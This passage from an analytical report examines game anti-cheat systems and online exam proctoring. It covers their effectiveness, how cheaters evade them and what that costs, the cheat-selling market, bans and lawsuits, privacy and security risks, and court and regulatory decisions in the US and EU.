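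Such an audit would also clarify EA's claims that Javelin has "99%+ accuracy" and a false-positive rate below 1%, which EA published without explaining its method. Accuracy is a weak test when cheaters are rare. An Apex match can have 60 players, so if cheaters were spread randomly, an infection rate of 4.1% of matches would mean that about one player in 1,400 was a known cheater. A system that never banned anybody would be right for more than 99.9% of players. Even if the true number of cheaters were ten times as high, it would be right for about 99.3% of players.

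The meaning of EA's 1% false-positive figure also depends on whether it is a percentage of players or of bans. EA says it protects 57.1 million players, so wrongly flagging 1% of them would affect 571,000 innocent people. EA probably means that fewer than 1% of its bans are wrong, which is more believable.

### Evidence on deterrence

Most of the 30 students at Twente thought that proctoring would prevent cheating, even though it had caught almost none in their own experiment. Bergmans and colleagues compare proctoring to a placebo, which helps because people believe in it. Paredes and colleagues (2021) separately surveyed 106 students, and 58% thought that online proctoring would encourage honest behaviour. According to Balash and colleagues, who reviewed that research for their survey of teachers, the students felt they had fewer opportunities to cheat and feared that the software would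 catch them.

These answers describe beliefs, and students may behave differently. Surveys about cheating are also inconsistent. The Dutch study cites estimates ranging from 9 to 95% for the share of students who cheat. One survey found that students at an online university reported no more cheating than students at residential ones, while a German survey of more than 1,000 students during the pandemic found more cheating in online exams. Researchers who looked for copied wording and tracked internet addresses, instead of asking students, found that 26 to 34% of students in a large open online course looked up answers.

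Changes in behaviour provide better evidence. Scores fell by 10 to 20% when Dendir and Maxwell's university adopted proctoring. Fear of detection is a plausible reason if the software detected as little cheating as Proctorio did at Twente. But the university used a different product, Respondus Monitor, which may have caught or blocked more.

Monitoring can also make people drop out. Karim and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 295 online workers to take a test with or without a webcam proctor. They found that proctoring reduced cheating, but 30% of the proctored group withdrew, compared with 19% of the others. Those who left because of the webcam may have included would-be cheaters as well as honest people who didn't want a stranger to film them. An institution that measured cheating only among those who stayed would overstate its success.

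A university could test deterrence by telling two randomly chosen groups of volunteers that software will monitor their practice exam, but turning it on for only one group. A third group would take the exam knowing that nobody was monitoring it. The volunteers would need a reason to cheat, such as a prize for high scores. If the first two groups scored equally far below the third, the warning alone would explain most of the effect. A less intrusive measure might then deter cheating just as well. Bergmans and colleagues suggest a live proctor who watches a small group without recording it, though they haven't tested this.

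If the software deters cheating because students believe it will catch them, the effect may weaken as they learn how little it catches, whether from published experiments or from friends who cheated undetected. Dendir and Maxwell's data end in 2019, about a year after the software was introduced, which is too soon to tell whether the effect lasted.

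## How evasion develops and what it costs

Many students and players buy a way past monitoring software. Sellers of game cheats advertise their prices, so researchers have been able to study how stronger defences affect the cost of evasion. There is a similar market for cheating in exams and job interviews, but much less is known about it.

### From ordinary programs to separate hardware

The first game cheats were ordinary programs that read or changed a game's data in ways that Windows allows for any program. PC Gamer's *Riot taunts would-be hackers using physical hardware to cheat* (2026) recounts how game companies learned to block these programs, cheat developers moved into the kernel in response, and anti-cheat companies followed with their own drivers. In its account, cheaters then turned to direct memory access (DMA) cards, which copy the game's memory without going through Windows.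 The cheat can then run on a second computer, which the anti-cheat driver can't scan.

A full set of this hardware cost more than $1,000, according to Koskinas's January 2025 post *Vanguard hits new ‘Bans-Per-Second’ record*, and Notebookcheck reports that one device sold for $5,900. Riot responded to these devices by requiring some players to turn on the IOMMU, which controls what plug-in devices can read. It then found that this protection showed as active on some motherboards before it was working. Mohamed, a member of Riot's anti-cheat team, wrote in December 2025 that four manufacturers had released fixes and that Riot would require the update for players whose PCs resembled those of known cheaters.

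In May 2026, another Vanguard update reportedly stopped most of the remaining devices. Riot congratulated the owners on their "brand new $6k paperweight", which led some people to think the update had destroyed the hardware. Riot clarified that the update does no physical damage and that the devices can still work outside its games (Boukneter, 2026, *Riot responds to cheating claims about Vanguard blocking DMA devices*).

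Cheaters sometimes return to older or simpler methods. In early 2025, according to Koskinas, North American cheaters were buying hardware, Europeans had gone back to kernel cheats with stolen or fraudulent certificates, and Brazilians preferred a simple program that finds opponents in the picture on the screen and adjusts the player's aim. Such programs don't need the game's protected memory, and the game can't hide the picture from the player. Koskinas told Warren (2024), in *Valorant is winning the war against PC gaming cheaters*, that programs which watch the screen and fire automatically made up about 80% of the cheats in Valorant. He expected all cheating to go in this direction, and worried that AI models could learn to imitate human mouse movements.

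Chavez reports in *Vanguard x VALORANT* that DMA cheating is virtually nonexistent on games consoles, where the manufacturer controls the whole machine. Cheaters there instead buy adapters that make a mouse and keyboard look like a controller, which gives them a mouse's precision as well as the aiming help the game offers controller users. Riot's staff cheated in their own test matches to collect examples, and their detection system banned its first player within hours of the console version's release.

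### Stand-ins and covert AI assistants

Exam candidates first relied on notes, phones and friends, and proctoring companies responded with cameras, room scans and lockdown browsers. A candidate can also pay a stand-in to take the whole exam, which identity checks try to prevent. Some families will pay a great deal for a score. In the US college admissions scandal of 2019, prosecutors said that parents had paid the admissions consultant William Singer $15,000 to $75,000 per test to have someone take an entrance exam for their child or correct the child's answers. Those payments aren't a good guide to the price of a stand-in for an online exam, because the scheme depended on bribing test administrators.

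In 2025 two students sold an AI assistant called Interview Coder for about $60 a month. It showed answers to programming questions during job interviews and was designed to stay hidden from the interviewer. The students then founded Cluely, which invited customers to "cheat on everything" and raised $5.3 million from investors. Monitoring companies responded with software that looks for such programs on the candidate's computer, and some employers went back to interviewing in person.

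An AI assistant is probably easier to keep on sale than a game cheat. A cheat developer has to adapt the product to each game and often repair it after an update. The seller of an AI assistant can rent the model from an AI company and work mainly on hiding the program, and candidates can use the same product in many interviews and exams.

Buyers have little reason to trust a promise that the product is undetectable. Koskinas says sellers make the same promise about DMA hardware, whose users Riot bans in monthly waves. A player who loses an account can at least warn others in a review and start again, but an exam candidate may not learn that the assistant failed until the university accuses them.

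Organised cheating services can combine several kinds of help, such as supplying both the questions and someone to answer them. They threaten an exam board more than a student with a phone does, because one service can compromise a whole sitting. LSAC suspended remote LSAT testing in mainland China in 2025 because of organised cheating. There is no price survey of these services comparable to the one Collins and colleagues did for game cheats.

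### What cheat sellers earn

Collins and colleagues found about 20 cheat-selling sites through Google, then used SimilarWeb, a service that estimates web traffic, to look for similar sites until no new ones appeared. They left out Chinese and Korean sites and ended up with 80, mostly hosted in Europe and North America. The sites resembled ordinary online shops. They typically took credit cards, many published customer reviews, and most had a page showing which cheats were working. A month's access cost between $10 and $240.

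Cheat sellers don't publish their sales, so the researchers estimated them from web traffic:

**monthly revenue = average monthly price × monthly visits × share of visits that lead to a purchase**

They assumed that 0.7% to 4% of visits end in a purchase, a standard range for online shops. EngineOwning, the busiest site in their detailed sample, had 509,720 visits a month and an average price of $13.80, which gives estimated revenue of about $49,000 to $281,000 a month. For all 80 sites, the method gives 30,000 to 174,000 buyers a month and revenue of $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year.

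The top of the range is almost six times the bottom because the researchers didn't know how many visitors buy something. They checked their method against payment records from a lawsuit, which showed that the seller Veteran Cheats had sold 5,848 cheats for the game Destiny 2 in 19 months. Their method would have predicted at most 3,699, which suggests the estimate is low. However, the formula counts every purchase as a full month's subscription, which overstates the revenue from people who buy a single day.

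News reports often give a far larger figure of $8.5 billion a year, which comes from Intorqa, a company that sells game publishers intelligence about cheating. It is the median of a range from $5.1 billion to $13.8 billion, according to TechSpot's *Activision says the global video game cheat market could be worth* (2026). Intorqa used cheat prices for 15 games, traffic to 70 marketplaces and published ban counts, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Video game cheat economy grows into USD $8.5bn giant* (2026). Only $3.5 billion of the total is for cheat subscriptions, and the rest is for related services, such as playing on a customer's account to raise its rank.

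Even $3.5 billion is hard to reconcile with the Collins study. At Intorqa's average price of $34 a month, it would require about 8.6 million people subscribing all year, roughly 50 times the researchers' highest estimate of buyers. Differences in scope partly explain the gap. Intorqa included mobile games, and the researchers left out Asian sites, which can be very large. Chinese police said that a single ring they broke up in 2021 had taken in $76 million. But Intorqa is a vendor that benefits if publishers believe the problem is enormous, which is a reason for caution about its $8.5 billion figure. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *What are cheats and hacks?* (2025) mentions estimates of over £50 million a year, much closer to the Collins range.

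### Stronger defences and dearer cheats

Collins and colleagues developed 14 tests and ran them on 11 games in late 2023 to compare the games' defences. Most tests tried one thing a cheat might do, such as altering the game's files. The researchers recorded whether the anti-cheat system blocked the attempt, crashed the game, banned the account or did nothing. They ranked the games by the results, giving credit for severe penalties, and compared the ranking with average cheat prices on 21 sites. For 37 days they also recorded which cheats nine sites listed as working.

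| Game | Where the anti-cheat runs | Strength rank | Average share of time cheats were working | Cheats tracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valorant | Kernel, from start-up | 1 | 50% | 17 |
| Fortnite | Kernel | 2 | 70% | 29 |
| Battlefield 2042 | Kernel | 3 | 88% | 9 |
| Rainbow Six Siege | Kernel | 4 | 83% | 16 |
| The Finals | Kernel | 5 | 83% | 17 |
| Overwatch 2 | User mode | 6 | 74% | 10 |
| Apex Legends | Kernel | 7 | 77% | 25 |
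| Call of Duty: Warzone | Kernel | 8 | 72% | 15 |
| Counter-Strike 2 | User mode | 9= | 86% | 11 |
| Team Fortress 2 | User mode | 9= | 100% | 1 |
| Battlefield 1 | No separate program on the PC | 11 | 98% | 3 |

Cheats tended to be more expensive for games with stronger defences (a correlation of 0.948, where 1 is perfect), while a game's popularity had almost no relationship with price (−0.101). Cheats for well-defended games also tended to work less of the time (−0.765). The average cheat for Valorant worked half the time, compared with 86% for Counter-Strike 2.

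Yet for every game except Rainbow Six Siege, the sites listed at least one cheat as working throughout the 37 days. A player willing to pay and shop around could therefore probably find a cheat for almost any of these games. Valorant also had more cheats on sale than Counter-Strike 2.

The sample is only eleven games, so by the usual approximation the results are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.81 to 0.99 for price and from −0.31 to −0.94 for uptime. The uptime result also depends heavily on the games at the top and bottom of the ranking. Among the six games ranked third to eighth, cheats for the better-defended games tended to work more of the time, contrary to the overall pattern.

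A correlation can't prove that strong anti-cheat causes high prices, although it is hard to think of a better explanation for such a close match. It also can't prove that the kernel driver is what matters. Overwatch 2 has no kernel driver, but it ranked above two games that have one, and cheats for it were expensive. It bans players for lighter offences than other games do and requires a new phone number for each new account. Warzone's system runs in the kernel but detected none of the tests that involved the kernel.

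The uptime figures come from the sellers, who have an interest in listing their products as working. A working cheat can also get its buyer banned a few days later. The data are from 2023, and several of these games have changed their defences since then. Apex Legends, for example, now uses Javelin.

### Why difficulty doesn't eliminate cheats

A cheat developer has to defeat the anti-cheat system only once to sell the result to many people. The cost of doing so is shared among the buyers:

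**lowest sustainable price = monthly cost of upkeep ÷ number of buyers + cost of serving each buyer**

Suppose a cheat costs $20,000 a month to maintain and has 1,000 buyers. Leaving aside the cost of serving them, each must pay $20 a month to cover the upkeep. If stronger anti-cheat doubles the upkeep and 600 buyers give up, the other 400 must pay $100 each. Cheating has fallen by 60%, but the cheat is still on sale. It disappears only when no price would attract enough buyers to cover the upkeep.

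Resellers help cheat developers find those buyers. According to *Call of Duty's RICOCHET Team Details Its Fight* (Kicevski, 2026), developers often avoid contact with customers and leave sales to vendors and resellers, who may offer the same cheat under several names. Some of the 17 cheats for Valorant may therefore have been the same product.

AI coding agents could change these economics by letting people make their own cheats, as Koskinas says some now do. A cheat would then no longer need hundreds of buyers to pay for a specialist's time.

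### When a higher price is enough

Leaving conscience aside, a person has a reason to cheat if

**value of cheating > price + chance of being caught × cost of being caught**

Higher prices can stop most casual cheating, because a casual player might enjoy an aimbot but not enough to spend $100 a month on it. Valorant is the best example. Koskinas reported in January 2025 that fewer than 1% of its ranked games normally had a cheater, though this figure excludes cheaters Riot never detected. He also said that some remaining cheaters will spend thousands of dollars on accounts and hardware. A game company can tolerate a few of them because each one affects only a small share of matches.

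A career-deciding exam is different. Suppose passing is worth $50,000 to a candidate and being caught would cost them $100,000. Raising the price of an AI assistant from $60 to $600 would make almost no difference. Raising the chance of being caught from 2% to 20% would increase the expected penalty from $2,000 to $20,000, which is a much bigger change but still not enough to deter someone who thought only about money. That would take a chance of nearly 50%. Most candidates have other reasons to be honest, but a licensing body has to worry about the ones who don't. A high price also wouldn't stop wealthy candidates, so it may only make access to cheating less equal.

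The cost of evasion also depends on the cheapest method that still works. Some Valorant players bought $5,900 devices because Riot had made cheaper methods unreliable. An exam candidate already owns a phone, which the software on the laptop can't monitor. Blocking covert assistants on the laptop may therefore not raise the cost of cheating unless someone also watches the room.

### Bans and faster updates

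Banning an account achieves little if the player can open another one for free. Intorqa counted an average of 413,000 banned players a month across its 15 games and concluded that bans had not broken the cheat sellers' business. Hardware bans make returning more expensive. Activision issued more than 70,000 of them for Call of Duty in August 2026.

Hardware bans catch people who come back. *Riot claims victory in anti-cheat battle*, from esports.gg, reports that repeat offenders on the same machine made up the majority of Valorant's bans in late 2023. Riot could therefore recognise their computers, but the first ban hadn't persuaded them to stop. Koskinas admits that no ban is truly permanent. Activision says bans have also increased demand for stolen accounts. Chavez says Riot eventually reverses 4% of Valorant's cheating bans because someone else had taken over the account.

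Bans are more effective when they apply to a person rather than an account. South Korea requires national identity numbers for online gaming, so a banned player has to buy a new identity. Koskinas calls the results "remarkably effective". A university or licensing body can also ban people by identity, but it has less room for error, since a wrongly banned candidate can't open another account.

Epic Games' *Where can I learn more about the changes to cheating offenses?* explains that since April 2025 a first offence in Fortnite has led to a one-year ban from matches instead of a lifetime one. Epic also lifted lifetime bans that had lasted more than a year. Epic says it wants to let former cheaters learn from their mistakes. A shorter ban may also encourage players to wait it out instead of trying to evade it.

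Frequent updates are among the most effective responses. Riot releases none during its winter holiday, and in the 2024–25 break the share of ranked Valorant games with a cheater rose in several regions and briefly reached 10% in Brazil. After updates resumed, the worldwide figure fell below 1% again. More people may play or cheat during the holidays anyway, but the timing fits Riot's explanation that the pause caused the rise. Collins and colleagues saw a similar effect in The Finals, where half of the cheats they were tracking stopped working within a day of one update. After another update, five cheats were unavailable for two to seven days and then came back.

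Riot updates its detection quickly but often delays the resulting bans. If it banned cheaters immediately, a cheat developer could change one thing at a time and find out exactly what Riot had detected. The delay slows this testing, but it also lets cheaters play against more honest players before they are banned. In 2024 the median cheater in Valorant completed six games before a ban. Riot has since begun restoring the ranking points that players lose to cheaters.

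Exam boards can delay their response too. But if the software shows everyone what it flagged during a practice exam, someone selling a covert assistant could use that exam to test the product.

### Lawsuits and criminal law

Most countries have no law against cheating in games, so companies have often sued cheat sellers for copyright infringement, arguing that a cheat is an unauthorised adaptation of the game. Courts have disagreed about this. Blizzard lost such a case against the seller Bossland in Germany, but later won $8 million in the United States, where Bossland didn't defend itself. Bossland has since closed. In 2024 the European Union's highest court made the argument harder to use by ruling, in *Sony v Datel*, that software doesn't infringe the copyright protection for computer programs if it changes only the values a game stores in memory and not the game's code.

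Bungie, the company behind Destiny 2, sued several cheat sellers and won $6.7 million from one of them, Lavi Cheats. When Collins and colleagues checked, all the sites that Bungie had sued were still in business, but only one still sold a cheat for Destiny 2. The lawsuits may therefore have helped Bungie without protecting other companies' games. In another case, a jury awarded Bungie only $63,200 from the seller AimJunkies, according to PC Gamer's *Activision wins $14.5 million in lawsuit against Call of Duty cheat maker*.

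Activision won a judgment of about $14.5 million against EngineOwning in 2024. According to Windows Central, the court calculated most of that sum by multiplying the number of known users by a fixed amount. The defendants had stopped taking part in the case the year before. TorrentFreak's *Activision Wins $14.5m Judgment After EngineOwning Cheat Makers Bailed Out* reports that EngineOwning was still selling Call of Duty cheats after the judgment. The company had apparently moved from Germany to Dubai, which could make the money hard to collect.

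Activision has since targeted the whole sales network. By September 2026 it had disrupted more than 375 reseller operations, sent over 80 demands to stop and helped shut down 31 main vendors. *Call of Duty Just Took Their Modern Warfare Vs. Cheaters* (Parreno, 2026) describes a video of someone delivering one of these demands to the home of an Ohio seller, Elocarry, who then agreed to stop. Activision can close sellers, but these figures don't show how many of their customers stopped cheating and how many bought from someone else.

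China treats selling cheats as a crime. Police working with the game company Tencent arrested some 120 people over cheats for PlayerUnknown's Battlegrounds in 2018, according to Gizmodo Australia. GamesIndustry.biz's *Tencent helps bust "world's biggest" cheating operation* reports that in the 2021 case police arrested ten people, seized assets worth $46 million and destroyed 17 cheats. Losing most of its revenue hurts a ring more than a judgment that nobody can collect. But arrests don't always stop people from starting again. BestHub's *How Chinese Police Dismantled a $20M Game Cheat Syndicate*, an undated account from a minor website, says several of the 21 suspects in another case had earlier convictions for similar offences.

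South Korea banned making and distributing cheats in 2017, but the penalty is modest. According to Lee, a reporter for Digital Today, the maximum is one year in prison or a fine of 10 million won (about $7,700), while some sellers earn hundreds of millions of won. The law has no specific penalty for users, so companies have tried accusing some users of obstructing business. Lee reports that the game company Krafton had permanently restricted about 7.81 million accounts by November 2025 and that the industry was still struggling to get results. Lawmakers have proposed longer sentences for sellers and penalties for users, but critics consider criminal punishment for players excessive. Many of the people running automated accounts are abroad, where Korean police can't easily reach them.

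These legal tools would be of little use against an ordinary chatbot, because its maker sells it for legitimate purposes. An exam board or employer might have a better case against a company that advertises an assistant for secret use in exams or interviews.

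## Limiting the intrusion on privacy and security

Most people whose devices carry monitoring software never cheat. Software that makes cheating harder therefore also gives game companies access to honest players' computers, or proctoring companies a view of honest students' bedrooms. How serious the intrusion is depends on what the software can read, what it sends from the device, how long the data is kept and who may look at it.

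### What monitors read and what they send

The table gives seven examples. The entries on games rely on Dorner and Klausner. Those on exams come from a Dutch appeal judgment reproduced in Eskens's *Annotatie bij Hof Amsterdam 1 juni 2021* (2021), the US District Court for the Northern District of Ohio's decision in *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University* (2022), and an exam notice from Bocconi University in Milan (2025).

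| Monitor | Reads or records | Where the data goes |
|---|---|---|
| BattlEye | Memory, running programs, open windows, network connections | Its server regularly receives details of programs and game files, and more if a player looks suspicious |
| Easy Anti-Cheat | Hardware serial numbers, drivers, programs, open windows | Its server receives hardware identifiers and driver logs, whether or not it suspects the player |
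| FACEIT | Drivers and programs, from start-up | The company receives the record when the player opens its software |
| Vanguard | Drivers, programs, memory | Riot receives hardware identifiers, lists of drivers and crash reports |
| Proctorio, University of Amsterdam, 2020 | Screen, webcam, sound, keystrokes, some details of the computer | Encrypted storage in the EU; a person views recordings that the software flags |
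| Live proctoring, Cleveland State University, 2021 | Identity card, bedroom, the student during the exam | The proctor and other students could see the room; an outside company kept the recording |
| Network checks, Bocconi University, 2025 | Domain names of websites, device address, connection times, classroom | The university checks an individual's traffic only if it suspects misconduct |

The monitoring tool with the deepest access to a computer doesn't necessarily expose the most about its user. A kernel driver could read almost anything on a PC, including private documents, without copying it. BattlEye's driver, for example, intercepts calls to the part of Windows that checks passwords at login, but Dorner and Klausner don't report that it collects any passwords. A webcam has much less access to the computer, but its purpose is to send pictures of a person's face and home to somebody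 else.

Riot says that Vanguard's driver neither collects nor sends information about the computer, while Dorner and Klausner say that Vanguard does send Riot system information. Both can be true, because Vanguard also has a user-mode component that communicates with Riot's servers. Riot's statement covers only the driver, so a player who wants to know what leaves the PC would need to ask about the whole program.

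Browser extensions can have broad access too. Balash and colleagues found that Proctorio's extension requested 22 different permissions. Honorlock's became active on any page whose address matched certain patterns, one of which returned about 316,000 results in a 2021 Google search. Some of these were probably ordinary course pages, so the extension could be active when the student wasn't taking an exam. Balash and colleagues also read the privacy policies of 25 proctoring services. All of the services disclosed that they used the webcam and collected IP addresses, and 18 disclosed that they shared information with third parties.

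Retention periods are harder to find. Erasmus Magazine's *Court sides with University of Amsterdam on use of surveillance software* links to an article about filmed exams whose headline promises to keep the footage for six weeks. The length matters because it determines how much a thief could steal at once:

**recordings held = new recordings per week × weeks kept**

A company that records 10,000 exams a week would hold 60,000 recordings under a six-week limit and 520,000 under a one-year limit.

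### The comparison with rootkits

Players often call kernel anti-cheat a rootkit, a kind of malware. Dorner and Klausner tested the comparison by listing seven traits of rootkits and giving each anti-cheat system one point for each one it had. They classified a system as rootkit-like if it scored at least four.

| Trait | BattlEye | Easy Anti-Cheat | FACEIT | Vanguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evades other software or analysis | – | – | Yes | Yes |
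| Disguises its own code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Starts with the computer | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Allows remote access and control | Yes | – | – | – |
| Sends information out | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulates network traffic | – | – | – | – |
| Is hard to remove | – | – | Yes | – |
| **Score** | **3** | **2** | **5** | **4** |

Vanguard got its point for evasion because it hides areas of memory from every other program on the PC. FACEIT got the same point for refusing to run in a virtual machine, which malware also does to avoid analysis, and for making players turn off Windows' virtualisation feature. FACEIT also lacked clear instructions for removing the software or reversing the changes it required to Windows. For comparison, the researchers scored Flame, malware that Kaspersky discovered in the Middle East in 2012. It also got five points, though for a different combination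 of traits.

Some of the scoring decisions are debatable. Easy Anti-Cheat also blocks games in virtual machines but got no point for evasion. Vanguard got no point for remote control, although Riot can disable or uninstall it remotely, which the researchers describe as a severe risk if an attacker took over the feature. FACEIT got a point for removal because instructions were missing, but the researchers don't show that any files stayed behind. Vanguard only just scored high enough to count as rootkit-like. By the same scoring, it would get three points and fall below the threshold on a PC that uses Riot's 2026 option to load the driver only during play.

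The count also leaves out the most important differences between Vanguard and Flame. Players install Vanguard knowingly, know which company made it, and can remove it from the normal list of applications. None of this was true of Flame's victims. The individual traits are therefore more useful than the label. Starting with the computer and sending out a log of every program are both intrusions, whatever the software is called.

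Defenders of kernel anti-cheat reply that it can't work without this access. Alangari and Alharbi largely agree. In their review, kernel drivers and programs that scan other processes were the most effective defences against cheats that inject code or run in the kernel, because they have rootkit-like privileges. This is a good argument for letting a monitor read memory during play, but a weaker one for letting it run all day or send a list of programs to a server. Deep access also doesn't guarantee good detection, as Warzone showed.

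The access may also need the player's permission under European law. Alangari and Alharbi summarise an analysis by the legal researcher Greidanus, who argues that scanning beyond the game's own process is generally not "strictly necessary" under EU privacy rules and so requires informed consent. Greidanus found that most games' policies mentioned anti-cheat only vaguely. A policy might say that the software monitors memory without disclosing that it runs in the kernel, scans other programs or may take screenshots. Players who accept such a policy haven't given informed consent to those practices.

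### What students object to

In the survey by Balash and colleagues, 52% of the 102 students agreed that exam proctoring was too invasive, and only 39% preferred an online proctored exam. Just over half were at least somewhat concerned about installing the software on their own computers. Many still accepted proctoring as a reasonable tradeoff during the pandemic, when the alternative was an exam hall. Some trusted the software because they believed their university wouldn't expose them to harm. That trust places considerable responsibility on the university, which may know little about how the software works.

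The students were more comfortable with lockdown browsers, keyboard restrictions and even a live proctor than with recordings of their screen, camera or microphone. They were least comfortable with software that monitored their browser history.

That last result is a problem for anyone enforcing a ban on AI, because a list of visited websites is among the most direct evidence that someone used a chatbot. Monitoring software could reduce the problem by looking only at pages opened during the exam, checking them on the student's own computer against a list of AI services, and reporting only the matches. The university would never receive the web address of the student's bank or doctor, but it would also miss any AI service that wasn't on the list.

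### When the monitor itself is the danger

Monitoring software can make a computer less secure even if its maker has good intentions. In 2021, researchers at the Dutch security company Computest discovered a flaw in Proctorio's browser extension. A malicious web page could have used the flaw to run code on other sites the student was logged in to and read private data such as email. Proctorio fixed the flaw after Computest reported it. Students had little choice about this risk because their universities required the extension for exams.

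People inside a company can also abuse the access. In April 2013, the anti-cheat program of ESEA, a platform for competitive matches, secretly used players' graphics cards to mine bitcoin worth less than $4,000. New Jersey's attorney general later said that this had affected about 14,000 computers, and the company agreed to a $1 million settlement, most of it suspended. Players had willingly installed the program to prevent cheating, but their consent did not protect them from an update that did something else.

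Attackers can use a signed driver to harm computers whose owners never installed it. In August 2022, the security company Trend Micro reported that criminals had used the anti-cheat driver from the game Genshin Impact to switch off antivirus software before a ransomware attack. They brought their own copy of the driver, and Windows accepted it because it had a valid signature. Cheat developers get into the kernel in much the same way. The publisher of such a driver therefore creates a risk for both its customers and other people, and uninstalling the game doesn't remove that risk.

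These three incidents don't show how often monitoring software causes harm, and millions of people have used it without any known breach. But if a university requires one program on 30,000 laptops, any flaw in that program affects all of them. The university should weigh that risk against the benefit before it requires the program, especially if the benefit is as small as the Twente experiment suggests.

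### Room scans in Ohio

Aaron Ogletree studied chemistry at Cleveland State University, a public university in Ohio. In January 2021 he objected to a course rule that let proctors ask students to show their surroundings, and the professor removed it. About two hours before a remote test in February, the university's testing service told him a proctor would check his surroundings anyway. He replied that he had confidential tax documents out and no time to put them away. He then showed the proctor his surroundings, which took less than a minute. The proctor later testified that she saw no tax documents.

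The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches by the government, including public universities. Judge J. Philip Calabrese ruled that the scan was a search, even though cameras are common and no other student was known to have objected. He then weighed four factors:

1. **The privacy interest.** The home has the strongest protection in Fourth Amendment law, and Ogletree was an adult, so cases about searching schoolchildren didn't apply.
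2. **The character of the intrusion.** The scan was short and he could choose where to point the camera. But he had little warning, few alternatives during the pandemic, and other students could see his room.
3. **The university's purpose.** Protecting the integrity of exams was legitimate, as Ogletree himself accepted.
4. **Effectiveness.** The university offered little evidence that scans worked. Professors used them inconsistently, and a student could still get a phone or notes from another room.

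Only the university's purpose counted clearly in its favour, and the judge held the scan unreasonable. The university had also argued that the alternatives Ogletree suggested, such as software that detects suspicious movement, were ineffective and sometimes didn't suit students with disabilities, although it was using such software at the time.

Cassulo (2023), in *Ogletree v. Cleveland State Univ*, explains that the court barred the university from scanning Ogletree's room unless he gave express consent or had a reasonable alternative. The order applied only to him. The appeal ended in December 2023, according to the court-records service PacerMonitor. Benne, in *The Constitution and Online Exams*, says the decision was "later vacated for procedural reasons", so other courts don't have to follow it, though they may find the reasoning persuasive. The decision would not directly help students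 at private universities, because the Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict those universities.

Benne notes that the district court never decided whether Ogletree had consented by doing the scan. He thinks courts deciding this question should consider the teacher's power over the student and whether the student knew that refusal was possible. The proctor at Cleveland State knew of no policy on refusals. She said that if the student had refused, she would have allowed the student to take the test and told the professor. Expecting the professor to be told might well discourage a student from refusing.

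### Two European decisions

Student councils and a student sued to stop the University of Amsterdam from using Proctorio. They lost, and lost again on appeal on 1 June 2021. Eskens reproduces the judgment, which is provisional because it came from summary proceedings, a fast procedure. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, allows a public university to process personal data if this is necessary for its public task. The court accepted that proctoring was necessary during the pandemic because the campus was closed and some exams tested factual knowledge that an essay or an open-book exam couldn't test. The university had used proctoring only for exams without a suitable alternative.

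The students had suggested recording only now and then, or blurring part of the picture. The court said either change would make it harder to tell afterwards whether someone had cheated. It noted that a person always checked what the software flagged. The students feared facial recognition, but gave no concrete evidence that the university used it. They also did not persuade the court that outsiders could view the recordings.

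The university had first required scans of the whole room but then asked only for a scan of the desk. The students found a later exam with a full room scan, which the court treated as an isolated incident. The judgment therefore does not endorse room scans. The Dutch education minister drew a similarly limited conclusion, that universities can arrange proctoring in a way that complies with the GDPR, in a reply published by the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2021).

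In assessing necessity, the court relied on the danger of large-scale fraud, such as students sharing answers in WhatsApp groups. That danger was real, but necessity should also depend on how much the software reduces the danger. The Twente experiment, which tested the same software, would have been relevant evidence.

In Italy, a student's complaint led to the opposite result. On 16 September 2021 the data protection authority fined Bocconi University €200,000 for its use of Respondus, according to EDRi's *No biometric surveillance for Italian students during exams* (2021). Portolano Cavallo's *The Italian Data Protection Authority fines Italian university Bocconi* explains that the university had processed biometric data and profiled students without a proper legal basis. Its privacy notice was also unclear about how long the university kept the data and about transfers to the United States.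 The GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database of fines, lists the rules on impact assessments and privacy by design among the provisions in the case.

The two decisions are compatible because they applied the GDPR to different software and different facts. The Amsterdam court saw no evidence of facial recognition, while the Italian authority concluded that Bocconi was processing biometric data. A university can't rely on the Amsterdam ruling without checking which functions its software has and what it has told students about them.

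Bocconi University still uses Respondus's lockdown browser, but its 2025 notice describes a more limited way of looking for AI use. If the university suspects misconduct, it may check the traffic that a student's device sent over the campus Wi-Fi during the exam, solely to find out whether the student used AI tools or other software to alter the result. The English version of the notice lists the domain names the device requested as data the university may check. These would show that a student contacted a chatbot's website but not what the student asked. This method is less intrusive, but it would miss AI use on a phone connected to a mobile network.

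### Biometric suits in Illinois and the EU's AI Act

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is unusually strict. It requires a company to publish a retention policy and get a person's written permission before collecting biometric data, such as a scan of the shape of their face. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Students have sued both proctoring companies and universities under the act. In *Patterson v. Respondus* (2022), a federal court let students pursue claims against Respondus. But courts dismissed suits against Northwestern, DePaul and Bradley universities because their student lending makes them financial institutions, which the act exempts. Students can therefore sue the vendor, but often not the university that required them to use its software.

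The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is used for "monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour of students during tests" at educational and vocational institutions. High-risk systems are legal, but their makers must manage risks, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. Institutions that use these systems also have duties, including assigning competent people to oversee them.

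These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law has moved the date to 2 December 2027. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) says the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, gives the same new start date in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. In the meantime, universities in the EU still have to comply with the GDPR.

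The category probably covers software that flags eye movements or voices. It probably excludes lockdown browsers that block programs on a fixed list, because they involve no AI, and game anti-cheat, because it doesn't monitor school tests. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that infers students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A proctoring company that claimed to detect guilt or nervousness from a student's face would risk breaking that ban.

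### A proportionality test

Lawyers use the word "proportionality" for the question of whether an intrusion is justified by what it achieves. The cases above suggest a test in four steps:

1. **Need.** What harm does the ban prevent, and does the exam or game have to take a form that requires monitoring?
2. **Effectiveness.** How much forbidden help does the monitor stop, catch or deter?
3. **Least intrusive means.** Would less access, less recording or a shorter retention period work about as well?
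4. **Real consent.** Do people know what the monitor does, and can they refuse without a serious loss?

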